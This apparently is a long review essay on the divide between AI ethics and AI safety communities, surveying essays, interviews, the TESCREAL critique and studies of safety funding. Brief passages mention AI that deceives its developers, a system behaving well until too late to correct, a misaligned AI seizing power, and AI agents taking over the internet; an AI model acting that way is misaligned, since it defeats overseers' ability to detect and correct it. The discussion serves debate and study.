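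Lovely also tests the suspicion that companies promote talk of extinction for their own benefit. Nearly 700 people had signed the extinction statement, most of them academics, and only one ran a publicly traded company. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM had signed, nor had any Meta executive. Lovely asks why the technology giants' leaders were missing from the list if they wanted to spread the idea. Deborah Raji, whose study of real accidents the previous section described, suggests that companies that have to be the villain would rather be accused of something abstract and distant. Lovely finds this more plausible.

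His interviews give less support to the claim that many people hold both concerns. Most of the ethics researchers he spoke to expected worse discrimination in prisons and lending, harsher workplaces and a richer technological elite, but not extinction or complete technological unemployment. Those who told him the two positions were compatible were mainly people worried about extinction. His best example is Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed the extinction statement. Bowman has done research to reveal and reduce bias, reviews papers for the main AI ethics conference, and has called for more researchers to work on safety.

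Lovely discloses that he once received a grant from a fund linked to effective altruism, volunteered as a local organiser for the movement and gave 10 to 20 percent of his income to charities working on global health and against factory farming. He was wary of the movement's AI wing at first because avoidable suffering was already happening. This history makes him a credible source on why someone might hold both concerns, though he came to them through the movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and people. He concedes that there are real trade-offs between immediate and speculative harms, and ends with the phrase "capitalism versus humanity".

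Piper, also a journalist, had made a case similar to Lovely's in 2022. In *Why Worry?*, the editors of the magazine Asterisk introduced an issue on AI by saying that they worried about everything from privacy and inequality to the end of life on earth. They denied that their issue was a distraction, partly because they thought people would need a stable democracy to get through the changes ahead. *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, by the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023), likewise treats social disruption as a grave outcome in itself, which could bring war, addiction and unreliable supplies of food and electricity. He offers remedies only in his own technical field and pleads for people from other disciplines to work on the rest.

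### Ethics researchers who grant the larger risk

Essays by people on the ethics side who accept that catastrophe is possible usually reach a different conclusion. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied to the extinction statement the day after it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accept that the year's advances may have made it more likely that a future system will go rogue and wipe out humanity, but deny that reducing this risk is a global priority. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner.

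That argument shows which danger may come first and gives a good reason to worry about misuse, but it doesn't show that the later danger is smaller. It mostly changes the order of priorities among very large harms rather than shifting attention from catastrophe to biased hiring, since many people in AI safety also worry about criminals or terrorists using less capable systems.

AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but says its work concentrates on harms and benefits in the present or near future. It objects that superintelligence receives outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing. In the PDF version of its position paper, *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the group also criticises people who treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable, and quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that his company knows how to build it.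 Many safety advocates who want to stop the race to build it would agree with the criticism.

According to UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of ethicists led by the bioethicist Nancy Jecker argue in an article that predictions of distant disaster do the public a disservice by drawing attention away from today's problems and from AI's benefits. Yet they end the same article by proposing to take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns, and they want to know how major risks compare and combine.

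Even the claim that the problems are connected can be used to argue against a coalition. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a group of sceptics argue that work on present harms would also guard against longer-term existential risks. If they are right, people worried about extinction can support the ethics agenda, and no separate safety agenda is needed.

The table compares the main essays.

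| Essay | Who is speaking | Claims made | Evidence | What the writers ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, May 2023 | A philosopher and two computer scientists who reject the extinction statement's ranking | Accept that both risks exist | An argument about human misuse | Priority for other AI risks |
| The Boston Globe, July 2023 | Two fellows of the Center for AI Safety | Both concerns; connected problems | An argument about corporate incentives | Regulation of present and future harms, with no explicit call to join forces |
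| Brauner and Chan, August 2023 | Two safety researchers | Both concerns; connected problems; shared policies | Cases from health care, welfare and chatbots | Cooperation between people with different motives |
| Lovely, January 2024 | A journalist with past ties to effective altruism | All four | Three dozen interviews and exchanges | In effect, a common front against AI companies |
| Häggström, 2024 and 2026 | A mathematician mainly on the safety side | Both concerns; connected problems; more than two groups | Published work and his own conversations | An alliance against accelerationists |
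| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | An advocacy group focused on present harms | Both concerns | Policy analysis | Governance of the capable models that exist now |

### Who asks whom to step back

Häggström found that calls for the other side to leave the limelight come overwhelmingly from ethicists, though he had expected both sides to accuse each other of stealing attention. He could cite a Nature editorial whose title is a call to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, along with a list of similar complaints. From the safety side he found little beyond Hinton's comparison and the occasional snide remark from Yudkowsky. He says the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about the work that ethicists do, only about being told to stop talking. Lovely also noticed that people worried about extinction rarely attack AI ethics in public, and that the reverse is not true.

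Neither of them counted anything, and both have ties to the safety side. Häggström might well overlook slights that an ethicist would remember, although he is in a good position to hear what safety researchers say about ethicists when no ethicists are present. Bristow and colleagues list safety advocates who dismissed ethicists' concerns as arguments about status or as politically one-sided "pet issues", and some who gloated over the media attention their own ideas received. Jack Clark has also admitted that some colleagues ignored present harms. But Häggström's comparison covers only telling people to be quiet, not ignoring them. His finding is probably right within that limit, though it is weak evidence of which side has treated the other worse.

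One explanation for the asymmetry is that powerful groups don't need to ask anyone to step aside. Raji told Lovely that much of the animosity comes from one side having "way more money and power". Lovely cites an estimate that AI safety start-ups and non-profits received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 figure, but he could not find an equivalent figure for AI ethics. If power explains the asymmetry, safety researchers should have complained more in the years before ChatGPT, when books and studies on biased algorithms had won the public's attention and, as Yudkowsky told Lovely, people looked at you funny for taking extinction seriously. Häggström's only example from that period is one remark by Yudkowsky in 2020.

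A simpler explanation is that the two sides dispute the reality of only one of the harms. Almost all safety researchers accept that biased systems exist, so even those who think bias is a minor problem have no reason to call it imaginary. Many ethicists doubt that AI could cause extinction, so they consider attention to that risk wasted. This also explains why such calls continue when the safety side is losing ground. After governments moved away from existential risk at their 2025 AI summit in Paris, a Brookings analyst's *Are AI existential risks real* welcomed the change and urged policymakers and researchers to devote most of their time to more urgent AI risks.

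Häggström also offers psychological explanations, which he labels as speculation. Ethicists may have joked about the Terminator films so often that they came to believe their own jokes. Those who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He thinks such explanations are needed because ethicists rarely give good reasons for dismissing existential risk. But Lazar, Howard and Narayanan do give a reason for ranking it lower that doesn't require the risk to be zero. Speculating about the other side's psychology is also an odd way to begin an alliance. Häggström's third suggestion is more useful because it is directed at his own side. He advises safety advocates to talk less in public about people living millions of years from now and more about the danger to everyone alive today.

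### How much the testimony can establish

The essays show that some people hold both concerns, but not how many. The writers are not a random sample, since they often write because they hold both concerns. When Lovely asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, how his field saw existential risk, Bengio guessed that the proportion of people paying attention to it had risen from 0.1 percent to perhaps 5 percent. This was one well-placed person's impression, and it did not cover how many of the 5 percent also worried about bias.

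The writers who call for an alliance come disproportionately from the safety side. Brauner and Chan do, as does Häggström, and Lovely has ties to the movement behind it. Later contributions follow the pattern. *Humanity's Gambit*, a forum post comparing the stories that doomers, accelerationists and ethicists tell about AI, is by someone who admits to sympathizing with the doomers. Gideon Futerman published his own call for a coalition, *We are fighting a shared battle*, on the effective altruism movement's forum. On the ethics side, Lazar and his co-authors, AlgorithmWatch and Jecker's group all acknowledge the larger risk and then ask for more attention to something else.

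Part of the reason safety researchers write more of these essays may be that it is easier for them to say that both concerns matter. They only have to accept harms that courts and newspapers have documented, while ethicists have to accept a contested forecast and may fear helping companies advertise their products. Safety researchers have also had more reason to write such essays, because people accused them of causing a distraction and an essay on both concerns is a natural defence. Ethicists who hold both concerns may have had less reason to announce it. Kasirzadeh, for example, simply signed the extinction statement.

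The essays also show what people believe more clearly than what they do. Brauner and Chan described their research as AI safety work, though Brauner also studied uses of AI in public health. Häggström says that he has aspired to work in both fields, but that his part in AI ethics has mostly been teaching and committee work. He says his intellectual contributions and his "true heart" are mostly on the safety side. He would count as holding both concerns in a survey of beliefs, but probably as a safety researcher in a study of publications.

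## Splits inside each camp and positions that fit neither

An essay by someone who holds both concerns shows that a person can belong to both camps. Bristow and colleagues argue against starting from two groups at all, because the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out a great many people.

### The case that views are plural

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas begin by describing stereotypes of the two camps, which differ in more than the harms they focus on. The stereotypical "Ethics" camp looks for causes in society, dismisses recent excitement about AI as hype, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical "Alignment" camp looks for technical causes, thinks the excitement is justified, and expects geopolitics and competition to decide much of what happens.

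They see some truth in the stereotypes. They accept that the two groups differ in their values as well as in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. Alignment is mainly utilitarian and counts the interests of future people, while Ethics puts the worst off first or aims at equality. Two people could therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and still divide a budget differently. The groups also come from different academic cultures and have often had little contact, so they misunderstand each other. A further proposed difference, that Ethics has more faith than Alignment in developers' ability to fix things, is less convincing, because many safety researchers spend their careers on the technical problems they supposedly doubt anyone can solve.

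Their case against the binary is that views on AI vary along many axes. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, how much control individuals should have over AI systems, and whether openly released models will pose a significant risk. Some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously, and others on both sides don't. Journalists have since grouped views in similar ways. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from September 2026, has separate entries for the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists and AI ethics, among others.

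People could disagree on many axes and still form just two camps, if their position on one axis predicted their positions on the others. Bristow and colleagues say that positions may correlate with the divide, but that many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. They don't measure the correlations. The maps of opinion they reproduce are sketches, several from social media, and they know of no comprehensive attempt to map the field.

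Bristow and colleagues also have a practical reason to emphasise variety, because they fear that the stereotypes could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Political scientists call it ideological sorting when people's opinions on separate issues line up with the group they belong to, and sorting makes destructive conflict more likely. Their worry about sorting would be a good reason to stress the exceptions even if exceptions were rare, so it isn't evidence of how much sorting has already happened.

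Bristow and colleagues' best-known advice is to be a "surprising validator", someone who says publicly that the other side is right about something or that their own side is wrong. People believe a critic from their own group more readily than an opponent. A validator also breaks up what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where many members of a group privately disagree with its line but each thinks nobody else does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acted as surprising validators when they criticised Hinton. Bristow and colleagues also want governments to give different departments responsibility for different concerns, and they recommend joint projects, public participation in decisions, and empirical tests of disputed claims wherever possible.

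Bristow and colleagues don't follow the last recommendation when they discuss their own critics. They believe that a minority of people reject bridging the divide or deny that both sides have value, but they cite no survey. They withhold their two references for this opposing view, and five others, to protect individuals and to keep attention on the general pattern. One of the seven is their example of an ethicist acting as a surprising validator. Readers can write to Bristow and colleagues for the sources. Discretion is reasonable in a quarrel where people have lost jobs, but a reader of the paper alone can't find out who opposes bridging or how good their reasons are.

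Bristow and colleagues take a side on one of the issues they list as dividing people, whether AI companies benefit from talk of existential risk. They state as a fact that the companies do benefit, through publicity, recruitment, investment and regulation that burdens smaller competitors. They report that some ethicists want safety advocates to acknowledge this as a condition of working together. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the suspicion behind this demand, that the companies promote the risk for profit. He points out that experts with no company ties are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Both points are evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still benefit the companies. His remaining argument, that such a plot would be a stupid way to make money, comes closer to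 answering Bristow and colleagues.

### Where safety researchers disagree

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about the future of AI and the field's mistakes. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI seizes power, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven emphasised regulation, while two said they were not enthusiastic about it. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, though concern about safety played some part in the founding of all three.

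These counts can't be read as proportions of the field. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate disagreement. But nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and whose views are among the most pessimistic.

Three of the experts wanted to slow AI development, and three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Ben Cottier wanted more time because he was not optimistic about finding a good alignment method quickly and thought researchers would need to try many. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on weak models, push development to places with looser rules, and make progress more abrupt once the pause ended. The two disagree about whether safety research is shorter of time or of access to advanced models.

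The physicist Max Tegmark's 2025 forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* recast this disagreement as a new split between two camps. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. He wrote that one camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because it thinks somebody worse would otherwise get there first, and that the other doesn't want to race at all. According to him, the first tends to favour voluntary commitments and the second binding standards like those for medicines. People in both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement. He invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and none did.

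Replies to Tegmark repeated much of the argument over ethics and safety. One reader worried that naming the camps would make them more real. Another proposed a third group that wants to fund both alignment research and efforts to stop the race, and someone else called that group fake. A reader who had signed the 2023 statement declined to sign the new one because it also required public support for superintelligence, and he distrusted direct democracy. Tegmark's test groups him with the company chiefs, even though his reason for refusing had nothing to do with racing.

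People with almost identical fears about AI disagree about whether to work inside the laboratories. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported his comments while still working there and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent.

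Safety advocates also disagree about whether to involve the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a movement that has worked mostly behind the scenes, and some activists who would rather copy the climate campaign. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), in the same publication, argues for letting outsiders shape the message. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement is a poor fit for AI safety because advocates will have to keep changing their demands as the technology that makes AI dangerous changes. A mass movement that demands limits on the size of training runs, for example, can't easily switch to another demand when training runs stop being the main source of progress. These disagreements over tactics are compatible with a shared background, and in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* Leicht describes the movement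 as homogeneous. He traces this to its origins in effective altruism and the rationalist community, a network of people interested in careful reasoning, many of whom took AI risk seriously early on.

The dispute over open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is about which danger is worse. Some safety researchers want to restrict them because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. Belrose wants more of them, because she fears a world in which a small elite controls AI. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, takes the same side in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He calls the concentration of power the greatest risk, but he told an interviewer he would reconsider if he really believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction.

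### Where ethics researchers disagree

People in AI ethics disagree over whether to fix a harmful technology or reject it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Reformers would count it as progress if companies made the software more accurate by training it on more varied faces. Some critics accept the same finding but think better accuracy could make matters worse when police use the software, because recognising Black people more accurately also makes them easier to track. These critics would rather ban the technology, and San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019.

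The second disagreement, over working with companies, often divides people who have worked for the same one. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and says the company fired her, founded DAIR and now opposes the companies from outside, while Marian Rogers Croak worked on responsible AI within Google. An employee can change a product before its release, but the company can also overrule or fire her.

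A newer dispute concerns the field's own tools. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters in other complex systems to criticise the main approaches to making AI safer. It argues that bias measures and alignment share one mistake, the belief that improving the model will make the whole system safe. It is harsher about model audits and documentation, which many ethicists have spent years promoting, and calls them "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Its proposed alternatives include senior safety officers, serious self-examination after near misses, and rewards for employees who are pathologically critical.

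### Three people on several axes

The interviews and later statements show where three people from the safety side stand on several axes. Holly Elmore leads the campaign group PauseAI US.

| | Evan Hubinger | Holly Elmore | Nora Belrose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | Above 10 percent for extinction within a decade | Gives no figure, but finds it unacceptable that nobody can rule it out | About 1 percent for an AI takeover |
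| Main worry | AI that deceives its developers | Companies that expose everyone to a risk for their own benefit | Permanent, extreme inequality, at about 5 percent |
| Preferred remedy | Understanding the inside of models, so that people can detect deception | Public pressure for regulation and a pause | Open models, and no pause |
| AI companies | Works at one | Thinks much of the behind-the-scenes influence on them has done harm | Wants open models to compete with them |

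Hubinger and Elmore both think the danger is serious, but they have opposite attitudes to AI companies. Elmore's is much closer to that of Gebru, an AI ethicist. Like many ethicists, Belrose fears the concentration of power, but she opposes the pause that Elmore campaigns for.

The example supports the claim that safety is not uniform, but it does much less to show that the boundary between safety and ethics is unreal. Suppose that ten safety researchers put the chance of losing control of AI at anywhere from 5 to 90 percent, and ten ethicists all put it between 0 and 1 percent. The safety researcher at 5 percent is much closer to the ethicists than to her colleague at 90, and the safety researchers disagree with one another far more than the ethicists do. Yet their estimates would still be enough to place all twenty people in the correct group. Only overlap between the two groups' estimates,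 or evidence that the estimates predict little else, would count against the boundary.

The three do agree on the question that matters most for the boundary between the camps, whether AI is an existential risk, because the interviewer recruited only people who were at least somewhat persuaded that it is. Even Belrose's worry about inequality is a worry about existential risk. She thinks inequality could become permanent and spoil humanity's long-term prospects, whereas an ethicist could object to it even if it were temporary.

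Belrose's two figures, however, add up to about 5 percent. That was also the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, in a large survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom don't work on safety. If her estimates are ordinary for the wider profession, she belongs to AI safety more because of her work and colleagues than because of her forecast. The division into two camps would then describe communities better than beliefs.

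Some axes are less independent than others. A person's position on open models or a pause follows partly from their view of catastrophe, so disagreements on these questions don't cut cleanly across the old divide. Naam's support for open models depends on his low estimate of extinction risk, and Belrose judges that the danger of misuse by terrorists does not outweigh the benefits. Alex Turner, another of the 17 experts, would prefer slower progress but opposes a pause because he finds the fears behind it baseless.

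Both camps are split over whether to work with AI companies. On the safety side, Coxon and Hubinger share a forecast but made different choices. On the ethics side, Gebru and Croak share a concern about present harms and also chose differently. This is the best evidence here for a division other than ethics versus safety. Elmore and Gebru still don't form one group, since Elmore fears what the companies may build and Gebru objects to what they already do.

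### Sociotechnical safety

Some positions don't fit easily into either camp. Sociotechnical AI safety treats the people, organisations and incentives around a model as part of the system that has to be safe. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called for this approach in *Science* in 2023. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already criticised safety researchers for taking an interest in these factors only in relation to catastrophes that threaten human survival.

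Bristow and colleagues borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, which nearly everyone accepts, and the competing conceptions of it that people defend. Critics such as Gebru and Torres object to a particular conception of AI safety that has longtermist roots and gives superhuman AI a special place in human history. Someone can reject that conception and still offer another conception of AI safety.

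The Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab at Delft University of Technology takes its conception of safety from system safety, an engineering tradition older than the AI debate. Its methods resemble those of a safety institute for aircraft or power stations. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the lab's reply to the International AI Safety Report, describes its concern as unsafe or unjust outcomes, which often fall on marginalised communities. The lab shares that concern with AI ethics, so it fits neither stereotype, but it is closer to ethics than to research on controlling a superintelligence.

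Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, takes a position nearer the middle. She wants policymakers to keep unlikely catastrophes in view while concentrating on risks that people can already measure, and she recommends borrowing from aircraft certification and drug safety monitoring. Legislators could then act on observable failures without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming. Her proposal would help both camps with failures that show up in tests or in use, but it would help less against a system that behaved well until it was too late to correct, the case that worries Hubinger most.

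### Narayanan and Kapoor's third position

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study computer science at Princeton, accept more of the safety argument than most sceptics but still reject its conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform society over decades. They regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as incoherent. They therefore argue that policymakers should make society more resilient, and that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

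In an autumn 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that warnings about existential risk are "sincere but simply wrong" and harm AI safety. They were responding to the uproar over Coxon's resignation. They thought commentators had offered only two interpretations, that existential risk is real and imminent or that the people warning about it are insincere.

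In the first part of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede a great deal to safety advocates. They agree with the safety and effective altruism communities that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Months before COVID-19, an international panel warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only one or two dollars per person a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations they received. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is worse because its practitioners have no habit of modelling systemic disasters. They even think that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents might take over the whole internet deserves study. They also accept Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, giving the example of chatbots weakening journalism by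 drawing readers away from news sites.

They disagree with safety advocates about the implications. They think AI amplifies existing dangers, so they object to presenting AI-assisted biological attacks as a problem for alignment research to solve. Better vaccines and disease surveillance would help against a pandemic whether or not AI contributed to it. In their view, Coxon's prediction of extinction drew far more attention than the real attacks by AI agents that summer. This is a new version of the distraction claim, in which talk of extinction draws attention away from other catastrophes rather than from everyday bias.

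Narayanan co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, but in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026) he calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and says he is glad that people study them. This is compatible with the reply, since someone can welcome research into a danger and still think public warnings about it are premature. His concession is more persuasive because he criticized the statement, though readers may disagree about which camp he belongs to.

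Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends heavily on their forecast that advanced AI would take decades to spread, which safety researchers dispute in AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor supported the forecast partly with a list of about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime. Most of these still run on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The list shows that institutions have been slow to adopt newer tools for such decisions, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a system that could do most of an employee's job. If AI spread in a few years, governments would have much less time to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the two would find it harder to reject the case for slowing development.

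## Histories and field studies that find a real division

Most critics of the two-camp story think AI ethics and AI safety are closer together than it suggests. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, rejects the story because she thinks they were never together. In a July 2023 post, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, she objected to that popular word for the quarrel because it implies that the two were once one group.

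If she is right, people who call for reconciliation have misunderstood the situation, because AI ethics and AI safety never had shared beliefs to return to. Cooperation would be a new alliance, and each side could reasonably ask what it would gain and why it should trust the other.

Even people who want more cooperation support Bender's history. Roytburg and Miller, who aim to unify the two fields, describe separate methods, institutions and intellectual ancestries, and find that researchers mostly write papers with colleagues from their own field. The ideas share more history than the communities do. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warning in 1960 that more capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Ten years earlier, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he had warned that automation would put huge numbers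 of people out of work. He held early versions of both concerns before either field existed, but no group of his followers worked on both and then split, so his example doesn't contradict Bender's claim that there was no schism.

Separate origins don't show that two fields should stay separate. Genetics and biochemistry developed separately and then produced molecular biology together. Bender's history rebuts only one argument for cooperation, that AI ethics and AI safety were once united.

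Bender has since made a more radical objection. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal, written with three colleagues, for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, and Bender traces how people have since used the idea to decide where resources go. If she is right, "people worried about AI" may have no common subject. A program that scores welfare claims and a hypothetical superintelligence have little in common apart from the label. The objection is weaker for large language models, because researchers in both fields now study the same ones.

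### The TESCREAL account

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a history that gives ethicists a stronger reason to keep their distance. Their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday is about "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and extropians are an optimistic, libertarian-leaning branch of them. Singularitarians expect superhuman machines to transform the world abruptly, and modern cosmists look forward to minds spreading through space. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

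Gebru and Torres argue that a team building a system to diagnose one disease can test it because they know what it should do, but nobody can run an equivalent test on a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore ask why companies have made artificial general intelligence their goal. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind much of this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability persist among people trying to build general intelligence, and that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps those people avoid accountability.

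In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres said the profit motive explains at most half of the companies' behaviour. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history in these movements. Torres said they started the company because they believed superintelligence would be the turning point of human history. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, expecting to make money from it. Torres gave a similar account of OpenAI and Anthropic.

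Torres also says that AI safety came directly out of the same movements. An ethicist who accepts this will regard safety researchers as anxious members of the movements whose confident members run the laboratories, rather than as independent critics of the companies, and will see allying with them as allying with the problem. Gleiberman independently reaches a similar conclusion in *Effective Altruism*, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and arguing that its leaders turned transhumanism's optimism about technology into a concern with safety and existential risk.

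Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue of First Monday in which the paper appeared, declines to offer a rival vision of the future when defenders of general intelligence ask their critics for one. She wants people to apply computing to particular problems in particular fields, where they have a better chance of understanding and controlling it. Someone with this view can't easily join a project to make general intelligence turn out well, because joining would concede that general intelligence is the right thing to build.

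### Replies to the TESCREAL account

The strongest evidence in Torres's account concerns founders. Several of the people who started the leading laboratories believed they were building something that would change humanity's fate, and a historian who left this out would misdescribe them. Torres's claim that almost nobody would be talking about general intelligence today without these ideologies is harder to accept. In 1955, long before most of the seven movements existed, McCarthy and his colleagues already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Torres could answer that researchers had largely given up that ambition until people from these movements revived it and found investors. This is plausible, but it makes the movements one cause among several.

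Another reply is that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. An extropian may want technology to advance as fast as possible, while a safety campaigner wants to ban superintelligence and an effective altruist gives her money to malaria charities. Lovely, the journalist who wrote the Jacobin cover story, was once much like that effective altruist and distrusted the movement's AI wing. A defender of the acronym can say that the seven movements still form a bundle because they share readers, donors and institutions, even when their members fight.

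The organisation Globaia's guide to the paper defends it more carefully. It notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of them, and that the paper's claim concerns the ideas driving the race to build general intelligence. This answers the charge of unfairness but weakens the case against cooperation, because an ethicist asked by a safety researcher to co-sign a letter would still have to find out what that researcher believes.

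The origins of an idea also don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Fairness researchers now use regression to detect discrimination in pay and lending, and Galton's support for eugenics doesn't make their results less reliable. Similarly, whether people could lose control of a very capable machine depends on the machine and the people in charge of it.

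Gebru and Torres avoid the simplest form of this mistake by arguing that the old prejudices are still at work. But a history of ideas can't establish that claim about people living now. It would take evidence about what safety researchers currently think of disability or race, for example, or about which victims they overlook.

Many people also came to AI safety without passing through any of the seven movements. Hinton and Bengio spent decades on neural networks before they began warning about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that tying the field so closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles. Torres spent ten years among these movements, working much of that time on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics. This experience makes Torres a well-informed witness to the movements' ideas and shows that people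 who start in them can leave.

The account does identify one real conflict of aims. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build general intelligence and work on defined tasks instead. A safety researcher at Anthropic who hopes to build it safely cannot agree to that. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, might agree to much of it, although her reasons have more to do with catastrophe than with eugenics. The conflict therefore divides AI safety itself, along the line Max Tegmark drew between racing safely and not racing at all.

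### How the safety community grew

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting members of the AI safety community at AI events, when it was a close-knit group and not yet mainstream. In 2022 the group received a great deal of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, and Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents their study. It appeared in the same issue of First Monday as the TESCREAL paper.

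Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and examined four places where members produce it: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The study is descriptive and does not measure how common any belief is. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading research that members post on the same forums in her spare time. Each step makes the next more natural. This is what Ahmed and colleagues mean when they say that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

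Money helped at several of these steps. The researchers began with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. In the podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, on Overthink, Ahmed said the AI safety field had created philanthropies worth hundreds of millions of dollars. She said it had also helped set up a pool of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds basic research. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He asked how many other views of AI this crowds out.

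Some of the grants evidently went to people who had not adopted the funder's views. The Future Fund paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research, and Ahmed says they thought of it as just another grant and didn't look into the project behind the money. Ahmed takes this as a sign of how the community's influence spreads beyond its members. It also suggests that accepting safety money is weak evidence of what someone believes.

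When the study began, Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved a year later. The Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company in November 2022, but the community grew, so it can't have depended on one donor. ChatGPT came out that month and seems to have done more to raise public interest in AI risk than any grant.

Prizes attract outsiders to the community's questions, and the donor chooses those questions. In September 2022 the Future Fund announced a prize of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates about advanced AI. The fund was offering to pay people to prove it wrong, so it was not simply enforcing a doctrine, but an entrant who thought the real problem was police use of facial recognition had nothing to submit.

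Ahmed told Overthink that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The forums had no peer review, and a sense of urgency led members to build quickly on one another's posts. She also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

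People who come to AI safety later, from other careers, can find it hard to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and consulting. They called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

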